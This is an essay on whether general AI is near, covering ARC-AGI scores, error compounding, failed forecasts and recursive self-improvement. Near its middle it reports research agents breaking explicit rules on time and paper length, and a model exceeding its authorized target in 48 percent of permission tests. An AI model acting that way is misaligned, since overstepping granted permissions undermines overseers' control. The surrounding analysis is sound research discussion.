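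François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had similar doubts. Marcus quotes his remark from December 2017 that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" on most of the problems it had transformed. In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he created a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to measure it that way. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, memorizing old answers helps little.

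A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the average human test-taker's score at 60 percent. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent in May 2025. The *Results* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 percent in November 2026.

The third version replaced the puzzles with small video games without instructions, so players must discover by trial and error what their actions do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing this version, reported that people could solve every game and that the best AI systems scored below 1 percent as of March 2026.

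*Schema* (2026) sets out the scoring rule, which explains part of that gap. Level 1 of a game is worth one point, level 2 two points, and so on. An AI that completes a level earns those points multiplied by (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a first-time human player needs and a is the number the AI takes. The reward for using fewer actions than a person is capped. Taking twice as many actions as a person therefore earns a quarter of the credit. In a game with seven levels, an AI that finishes only the first, in three times as many actions as a person, scores about 0.4 percent. So the models of March 2026 may have completed some levels, but they learned the games far less efficiently than people did.

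Scores rose quickly over the following months:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | Not yet released |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% with adapter |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% with adapter |

The last two models have two scores because ARC Prize tested them in two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to any customer but rules out software built for the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra and reports that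 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher in that setup, at 81.2 percent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. The model also invented a shorthand for each game to record rules, positions and plans, in notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". But the standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted.

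These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that deep learning systems cannot handle unfamiliar problems. But they come from small games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not consider them proof of general AI. Not all models have matched them, either. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Doing well on one kind of unfamiliar problem and failing almost completely on the next is what Marcus meant by weak transfer.

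Weak transfer can also be reduced without a larger model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) compressed a publicly downloadable model to fit on a single graphics card and added software that let it test guesses and save what it learned in files. The system scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Weak transfer was a limit in 2018 and remains one for many models, but engineers have largely removed it from the best systems, at least on tests that critics of deep learning designed to expose it.

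### Hunger for data

The first of Marcus's ten limits is the amount of data that networks need. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can say at once whether she has any. Marcus and his colleagues had also found that seven-month-old infants could pick up an abstract pattern from a few examples in two minutes. By contrast, the image network that made deep learning famous in 2012 trained on about a million labeled pictures.

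Building a leading model still takes a vast amount of data, but a finished model now needs less data than earlier ones did to handle something new. A user can define "schmister" for a current chatbot in one sentence, and an ARC-AGI puzzle comes with only a few examples.

Some researchers have also tried to do without a vast training set. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44 percent of ARC-AGI-1's public test set but only 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a later network with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, reached 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Both networks score far below the large models. Vakde calls learning from few samples the most important problem in AI today.

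The schmister example makes the comparison with children look too simple, because a child who learns a word from one example may already have had a great deal of other training. In slides from 2025, described by the trade outlet PPC Land, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 110 trillion bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the 90 trillion bytes of text used to train a large language model. He used the comparison to argue that AI should learn from the physical world instead of from text.

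Deep learning still needs a lot of data, but general AI probably doesn't require removing that need. A company can train a model once and run copies of it cheaply, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. The need for data would be a serious obstacle mainly where the data do not exist, as with a new disease.

### Common sense and causes

Another of Marcus's limits has held up poorly. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected questions that people can answer without special training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. As far as Marcus knew in 2018, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. In a review of research up to January 2023, Leech and colleagues described language systems as passable on arbitrary queries.

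The claim about causation is harder to judge. Taller children know more words, because children grow and learn words at the same time. A network trained on heights and vocabularies can learn that the two go together, but Marcus argued that it has no built-in way to represent why. Separating causes from coincidences may be very hard through observation alone, but it is much easier for someone who can change one thing and see what happens.

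ARC-AGI-3 gives AI systems that chance. Frieder's agents tried a few actions at a time and recorded which rules the results confirmed and which they ruled out. ARC Prize describes the games as a test of whether an AI can build a causal model of an unfamiliar world, and concludes that GPT-6 Astra passed. Letting a system act seems to remove the limit in worlds as simple as these. But in the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. An economist studying a recession cannot rely on that, and cannot restart the economy to try again.

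### Errors that add up

A language model of the usual kind writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on the ones before it. LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta when he presented his slides, thinks this dooms the method. Let e be the chance that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and let n be the number of tokens. The chance that the first token is safe is 1 − e. If errors are independent, the chance that the first two are safe is (1 − e)², and for the whole answer:

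P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

At an error rate of 1 percent per token, a 100-token answer would have a 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, chance of being entirely correct. That chance halves roughly every 70 tokens, so almost no full page of text would be right. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent would only raise the halving length to about 700 tokens. On his slide, as PPC Land quotes it, LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)."

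Nobody disputes the algebra, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind it: every token carries the same risk, errors are independent, and a system that has made an error can never recover. The last is the easiest to doubt. A bookkeeper who enters a wrong figure can still get the right total if she finds and corrects it.

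Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which a system can get back on track. Suppose that each step has a 1 percent chance of taking a correct system off track, as before, but that a system already off track has a 20 percent chance at each step of noticing the error and repairing it. (The 20 percent is only for illustration.) The chance of being on track at the end is then very different:

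| Steps | No recovery | 20% chance of recovery per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

If the system can recover from errors, its chance of being on track settles at r/(e + r), where e is the chance of an error at each step and r is the chance of repairing one, so extra length stops mattering. The assumption that errors are independent has also failed, because what the system does after an error now depends on the error.

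In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) also reject the assumption of equal risk. They cite a measurement in which only about 9 percent of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. Most of the others follow almost automatically from the words around them. If only nine tokens in 100 can go seriously wrong, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so, a 100-token answer is right 91 percent of the time. But those nine are presumably the hard ones, and if each goes wrong 10 percent of the time, the figure falls to 39 percent. The researchers admit that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single test.

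Their argument about voting is stronger. In one experiment they cite, researchers had a model answer each math problem several times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points without any retraining. Voting works when the attempts go wrong in different ways, so it cannot help when they all fail in the same way because the model lacks a fact it needs.

Some evidence favors LeCun. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on long, repetitive tasks, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then dropped to zero, faster than his formula predicts. Errors seem to have made further errors more likely, so dropping the assumption that errors are independent can lower predicted accuracy as well as raise it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) offers a newer version of the compounding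 argument, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is the point in dispute.

Experiments can show whether systems recover from errors in practice, and mathematics is a severe test because one bad step can ruin a proof. By LeCun's formula, a model would need an error rate below about one in 140,000 per token to have an even chance of writing 100,000 tokens without a fatal error. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team thinks the proof shows the same abilities that the team's games test, including planning and memory.

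Errors do compound in a system that writes straight through without revisiting earlier steps. Checking, retrying and voting are modifications to such a system, and in mathematics they have been enough to overcome the problem. But mathematics is an unusually favorable case, because a proof checker can reject a bad step within moments, and few other kinds of work have a comparable tool.

### Is it still deep learning?

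Marcus does not think these results refute him. In 2018 he wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several, including tools that manipulate symbols according to rules, as algebra does. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building symbolic models of the games it played, but complained that outsiders still know little about how the system works. LeCun could similarly say that a model which checks and revises its own work is the redesign he asked for.

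People who disagree about deep learning often agree on its flaws but disagree about how to fix them. Optimists expect abilities such as planning to emerge from scale, while pessimists think researchers are missing some essential insight. The rise in ARC-AGI scores does not show who is right, because companies changed model size, training and the surrounding software at once.

Either explanation weakens the limits objection. If scale produced the progress, the flaws were not permanent, and if new methods produced it, the objection's third premise, that nobody has another method, no longer holds. Marcus can fairly claim credit for the idea of adding symbols to networks, but a critic who claims that credit can no longer argue that general AI is remote because the idea is missing.

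### Work without an answer key

Current systems are weakest where nobody can check the result quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and reviewers decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a very large gain in 13 months, but the agent still fell short on more than half the projects.

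Open-ended research is harder still. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference, with six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for running experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

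The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as findings. The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

How the agents failed is directly relevant to the argument about errors. They had instructions to send their drafts for review to other AI systems, which identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. Over dozens of rounds of review, the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. In Miranda's model, the rate of recovery depends on the ability to notice an error and do something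 useful about it. AI systems evidently can do both in mathematics, but these agents did not recover even with help noticing their errors.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew they were reading AI-written work, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures, so they are probably not due to one company's model or software. But both models are older than those that ranked highest in November, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to try newer ones.

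Memory is another weak point. Leech and colleagues noted that most systems could not learn continually, that is, take in new information while keeping what was still relevant from before. They added that many of their claims about AI's limits might be out of date within a year or two. This claim has partly held. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new long-term memories, and Frieder's agents remember a game only because they write files about it, while the network itself stays the same. The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also suggests that much still depends on what the surrounding software preserves. Notes and files may be enough, since office workers depend on them too, but an employee who had to relearn her job from notes every morning would not be much use after the first few months.

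Poor judgment in open-ended work and poor long-term memory are the best candidates for limits that still support the objection. Researchers have found both in the systems they have tested, and a machine that matched people across most cognitive tasks would need to overcome both. No one knows whether further scaling and modification will remove them. The essay *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* points out that the field's past successes against skeptics do not predict its future, which is a fair reason not to assume that these limits will fall because others did. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is building its next test around a related weakness in inventing new ideas and hopes to release it in early 2027.

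In his slides, LeCun also asked where his domestic robot and fully self-driving car were. AI's clumsiness in the physical world matters a good deal for HLMI but much less for general AI.

### Limits that offer no protection

Several of the flaws on Marcus's list never supported the objection. He complained that networks are opaque, that small changes to a picture can fool them, and that engineers cannot guarantee how they will behave in new conditions. A system with all three flaws could still be very capable, and each flaw would make it harder to control, so these flaws are reasons to worry about general AI sooner.

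Critics have nevertheless treated these limits as reasons not to worry. In 2018 Marcus wrote that apocalyptic fears still seemed to be the stuff of science fiction. According to The Decoder, LeCun considers doomsday scenarios exaggerated because the danger arises only with autonomous systems, and language models cannot truly plan. His argument holds only if harm requires an ability that the models lack. But the research agents worked unsupervised for six days, and their bad judgment did not stop them from breaking explicit rules about how to spend their time and how long their papers could be.

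Those lapses were harmless, but others might not be. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would exceed their permissions. GPT-6 Astra never did, but GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48 percent of cases. Sol is also the model that could not produce a publishable paper when Kirgis and colleagues repeated their experiment.

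## Why has general AI seemed far-fetched?

Many people considered general AI too remote to discuss without having any particular opinion about neural networks. Some had heard it promised too often to believe it. Others thought the term was meaningless, or that machines redesigning themselves were science fiction. These doubts concern history, definitions and how quickly technology changes a society, so a new benchmark score cannot resolve them.

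### Seventy years of wrong dates

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, announced in 1957 that the world now had machines that think, learn and create. He expected that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, as van Rooij, Guest and colleagues recall in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). An anonymous website, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), lists later predictions. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess title within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 a magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person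 in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. The roboticist Hans Moravec was confident in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by about 2010.

People made overconfident extrapolations long before computers existed. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated a general law of acceleration from the rate at which coal output doubled. He predicted that by or before 2025, progress would look like "a straight line to infinity".

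Anyone who knew this history had good reason to doubt the next confident prediction of when general AI would arrive. A website that collects only wrong predictions can't show how often predictions are wrong. But Simon and Minsky understood AI as well as anyone at the time, and their predictions were still off by decades, so an expert's predicted date for general AI is weak evidence.

Repeated failed predictions that general AI is near are a reason to distrust such predictions, but not to conclude that it isn't coming soon. Similarly, a passenger who has been told for an hour that the train is five minutes away can't infer that it is another hour away.

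A forecast based on the failures alone shows how little they prove. Laplace's rule of succession is an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It treats each year as another trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n years of failure, the chance of at least one success in the next k years is:

k / (n + k + 1)

The field got its name in 1956, so n is 70. The rule then gives general AI a 1.4 percent chance of arriving in the next year and a 22 percent chance in the next 20 years. The rule is crude because it ignores everything people have learned about AI since 1956. But someone who knew only that every attempt had failed should still put the chance of success within 20 years at about one in five.

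The failures do count strongly against the claim that general AI is inevitable. Fisher and Severini distinguish this claim from the weaker one that radical change is likely, and argue that the stronger claim carries a heavy burden of proof. The case for early discussion depends on neither claim, since its first premise is only that general AI may come.

### How have the doubters' forecasts done?

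Anyone who distrusts predicted dates for general AI should also distrust people who said "not for a long time", whose recent record is poor. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that score in July 2025, as Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. One surprise proves little, since things with a 2.3 percent chance sometimes happen.

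But there were many surprises, and in most of them AI progressed faster than expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of them, followed in November. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

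| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Computer is world chess champion by 1968 | 1997 | 29 years too soon |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work by 1985 | Not by 1985 | Too soon |
| Moravec, 1988 | Humanlike computers by about 2010 | Not by 2010 | Too soon |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | July 2025 | Too late |
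| AI researchers, 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | By November 2026 | About 28 years too late |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too late |

Todd is not a neutral judge, because in 2025 he published an article arguing that general AI might well arrive by 2030. But he counts his own wrong forecasts, and they too predicted slower progress than occurred. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem like these by the end of 2027.

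He found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record. Of its five settled predictions, only the Olympiad gold came true. The four misses include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the claim by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The two findings differ less than they seem to, because the website picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, five is a tiny sample, and a prediction that comes true a few months late still counts as a miss.

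The most admired long forecast came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 wrote an imaginary history of AI up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who didn't notice its date might take it for a "basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Alexander worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario, so he is not a neutral judge.

None of this shows who is right about general AI. Epoch AI, a research group, scored 421 people who had made forecasts for 2025, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. The median forecast was close on most benchmarks, but people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Someone can correctly predict next year's test scores and still be badly wrong about how much those scores matter. The record since 2022 is a good reason to take forecasts of fast progress in AI's abilities seriously,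 but a much weaker reason to believe any particular year for general AI.

### Too vague to forecast?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender think it is a mistake to argue about when general AI will arrive, because the term has no clear meaning. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they point out how much definitions differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no short definition. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined it by a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. By that standard, a very profitable product could count as general AI even if its abilities were unremarkable.

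They also argue that the vagueness helps the people who promote the term. Promises of AGI helped justify huge investments in data centers and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

Researchers who complain that the term "general AI" is vague have a point. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, two phrases that should have meant nearly the same thing produced forecasts 70 years apart. But if the term is too vague for anyone to say that general AI is near, nobody can say that it is a century away either. This objection therefore weakens the more common one, that general AI is too remote to worry about.

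Forecasters can also avoid the word. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two narrower milestones. An AI company reaches the first, a "superhuman AI researcher", when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The second is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The first definition is clear enough for a forecast to turn out wrong, though people will still argue about borderline cases because no company is likely to test the comparison in an experiment.

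Most long-run questions do not depend on a precise definition either. Nobody can say exactly when a person becomes old, but governments still plan for an aging population. If machines could do most office work for less than a living wage, society would face the same question of how people would support themselves, whether or not anyone called the machines general AI.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, which he made in 2015, became the best-known short statement of the far-fetched objection.

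The comparison with overpopulation on Mars is a stronger argument than its critics sometimes admit. A colony of 1,000 people that grew by 2 percent a year would take about 350 years to reach a million, so its planners would have plenty of warning. They would also know far more about living on Mars than anyone on Earth could have told them, so research on Martian overpopulation from 2015 would not have helped them.

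In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell first answered the remark literally, saying that Mars can support nobody, so even one person there would be too many. He then replied more seriously that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas governments and companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He suggested that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

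In Ng's comparison the danger builds up slowly, long after the first landing, while in Russell's it begins on the first day. Russell's fits better if the first general AI would already be hard to control, and Ng's if systems improve gradually, so that developers can learn from weaker ones. Ng's suggestion that nobody is close to setting out is now dated, because spending on AI has grown enormously since 2015. His point that the danger would give gradual warning depends on how fast AI could improve itself.

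### Can AI speed up its own development?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to make the next one easier to reach. Chollet attacked this idea in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that what a person can achieve depends on their body, surroundings, tools and culture as well as their brain, so no one can raise intelligence just by improving the brain. He also argued that science is already a self-improving system, because scientists use each generation's instruments and theories to produce the next. Its progress still looks steady, because each advance takes more people and effort than the last.

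The philosopher David Thorstad developed similar doubts more systematically in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He held that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders, including Chalmers, had not supplied it. He argued that good ideas get harder to find and that one slow step can hold up a whole process. One of his examples was computer chips, where keeping up the regular doubling of component density had come to take 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

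A simple model shows what the two sides need to be true. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability multiplies the amount of research done per month by k, and the next doubling takes m times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes m/k times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and k is 2, the later ones take:

| Research needed per doubling | 2nd doubling | 3rd | 4th | Result |
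|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.5 times (m = 1.5) | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months | Speeds up |
| Doubles (m = 2) | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Steady |
| Triples (m = 3) | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months | Slows down |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months, so something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would have to stop them. Good expected something like the first row, while Chollet and Thorstad expect the second or third.

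The history of science mostly provides evidence about m. For chips, research increased 18-fold over about 20 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 15 percent more research than the last, and m was only about 1.15. Ideas got harder to find, but not dramatically. This history provides much less evidence about k, because the number of scientists did not automatically grow whenever someone made a discovery. But if AI does the research, a company can run more copies of it, or a better version, as soon as it has them.

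The slow steps Thorstad describes can limit k. Suppose AI researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. AI that wrote code ten times faster would cut the total time to 55 percent, making progress about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. If AI can't speed up most of the work, k stays close to 1 and the intelligence explosion dies out.

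For decades people could argue about these numbers only in the abstract. In November 2026 METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that Anthropic was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. Because the figure describes overall progress and not just coding, it already accounts for any bottlenecks the company faces.

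The estimate is strong evidence that AI can contribute a lot to its own development. It does not show which row of the table describes the future, because we cannot infer from a single speed-up how much harder the next improvement will be. It also covers only one company, and its range is wide.

### The revised forecasts of November 2026

The same estimate led some forecasters to bring their dates forward sharply. Lifland, Kokotajlo and several of their colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027* (2025). In that scenario, written by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year for general AI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. Critics often treated 2027 itself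 as the group's prediction.

Their dates then moved in small steps. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their dates had barely changed. At that time Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 percent.

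Less than three months later, everyone who wrote the November update thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Nine days later, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

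Lifland and colleagues reached their date in several ways. A straight-line projection of how good AI is at choosing research directions gave the second half of 2027. Extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Their full model, fitted to the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods project the same recent trend, largely at the same company, and some rely on employees' impressions of their own productivity.

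The model also underestimated recent progress. Before the METR report, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November, and the group could not reach firm conclusions about why. This error does not support the view that general AI is remote, but a model that three months of news can upset so badly is not a reliable guide to the next twelve months. The larger panel of experts surveyed that spring had given a median of 2050 for a target easier than HLMI. Well-informed people thus give dates more than twenty years apart, and nobody can name the year with much confidence.

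### A normal technology?

Progress in the laboratory does not necessarily bring rapid change outside it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a phrase the UCL survey team also used. They distinguish between developing new methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Each step takes time, and adoption is usually the slowest because organizations have to change how they work. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about four decades after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned whole factories around many small motors.

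Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology. They expect AI to transform the world, as electricity did, but over decades, which would leave time for laws and institutions to adapt.

So far, the wider economy has behaved much as they would expect. Todd writes that most forecasters correctly predicted no large effects on economic output or employment by now. At the end of 2025, workers were using AI for only 5.7 percent of work tasks. Public worry also grew slowly. The forecasters whom Epoch AI scored had expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6 percent did.

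Revenue is the main exception. The same forecasters, who had a reputation for exaggerating how fast AI was moving, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by then. The actual rate was $30.4 billion. Customers evidently adopted the technology faster than even enthusiasts expected, though AI companies' revenue can rise long before their customers reorganize their work.

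A larger problem with the electricity comparison is that some important uses of AI do not have to spread through society first. AI companies can use their own research tools as soon as they build them, so recursive self-improvement could go a long way while hospitals and insurers are still negotiating contracts. A hacker can use AI without anyone's permission, against victims who have not adopted it. So although the comparison helps predict how soon AI will change an accountant's job, it is a poor guide to how soon someone could misuse AI or lose control of it.

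Fisher and Severini argue that disputes like this rest less on technical knowledge than on assumptions about how technology changes history. They mention that Hinton attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and calls himself "mildly depressed". Their argument is a good reason to include historians and economists in the discussion, but not to postpone it.

### A proof that it cannot be done?

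All these arguments are consistent with someone eventually building general AI. Van Rooij and colleagues went further and presented a mathematical proof that machine learning cannot produce humanlike intelligence in any practical amount of time.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of situations paired with what people did in them. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses humanlike behavior slightly more often than chance. If 50 of 1,000 possible behaviors would be humanlike in a given situation, chance is 5 percent, and the program only has to do a little better. Her method may even fail much of the time. They argue that this task is still intractable, meaning that the time it takes soon becomes astronomical as situations grow more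 complex.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Start with a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. It consists of examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to decide which.
2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method.
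3. Give it the examples from the puzzle, treating each input as a situation and each answer as a behavior.
4. Test the resulting program on new examples. If it beats guessing, the first possibility is true, and if repeated attempts fail, the second is.
5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts step 1. So Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method.

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy", however human it seemed.

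In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) located the error in the third step. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn from examples of human behavior, which is highly structured. For example, people who play chess nearly always follow the rules. But the examples in Hirahara's puzzle can follow almost any pattern, including ones that resemble a secret code. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s. A fast method might still be able to learn human behavior.

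Guerzhoy also showed that the same argument would rule out things machines can already do. Replacing "human behavior" with "labels for photographs" makes the steps imply that no machine can learn to recognize the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, which neural networks had been doing since 2012. The steps would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

He did not claim to have shown that general AI is achievable. Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behavior. It would also have to account for the built-in leanings of learning methods, which can make a particular kind of data easy to learn. He doubted that this style of proof could overcome these barriers. Even a repaired proof would concern machines that behave like people, whereas general AI only has to perform as well as people. A machine that did a company's accounts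 perfectly, in a way no human accountant would, could still take the accountant's job.

Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their minds. In a later paper announced by Radboud University, where van Rooij works, they maintain that research based on AI models will never adequately replace efforts to understand human thought. This claim could be true, and important for psychologists, even if general AI arrived next year.

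### The skeptics of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. Several well-known skeptics responded, conceding more than Ng had.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He did not think machines were trying to take over, and he complained that he had never seen a sophisticated account of how a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would succeed. But he wrote that superintelligent machines would presumably exist eventually, and that AI already carries many real risks. He thinks talk of doom has made matters worse by attracting investors, which has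 concentrated power in the companies that build AI.

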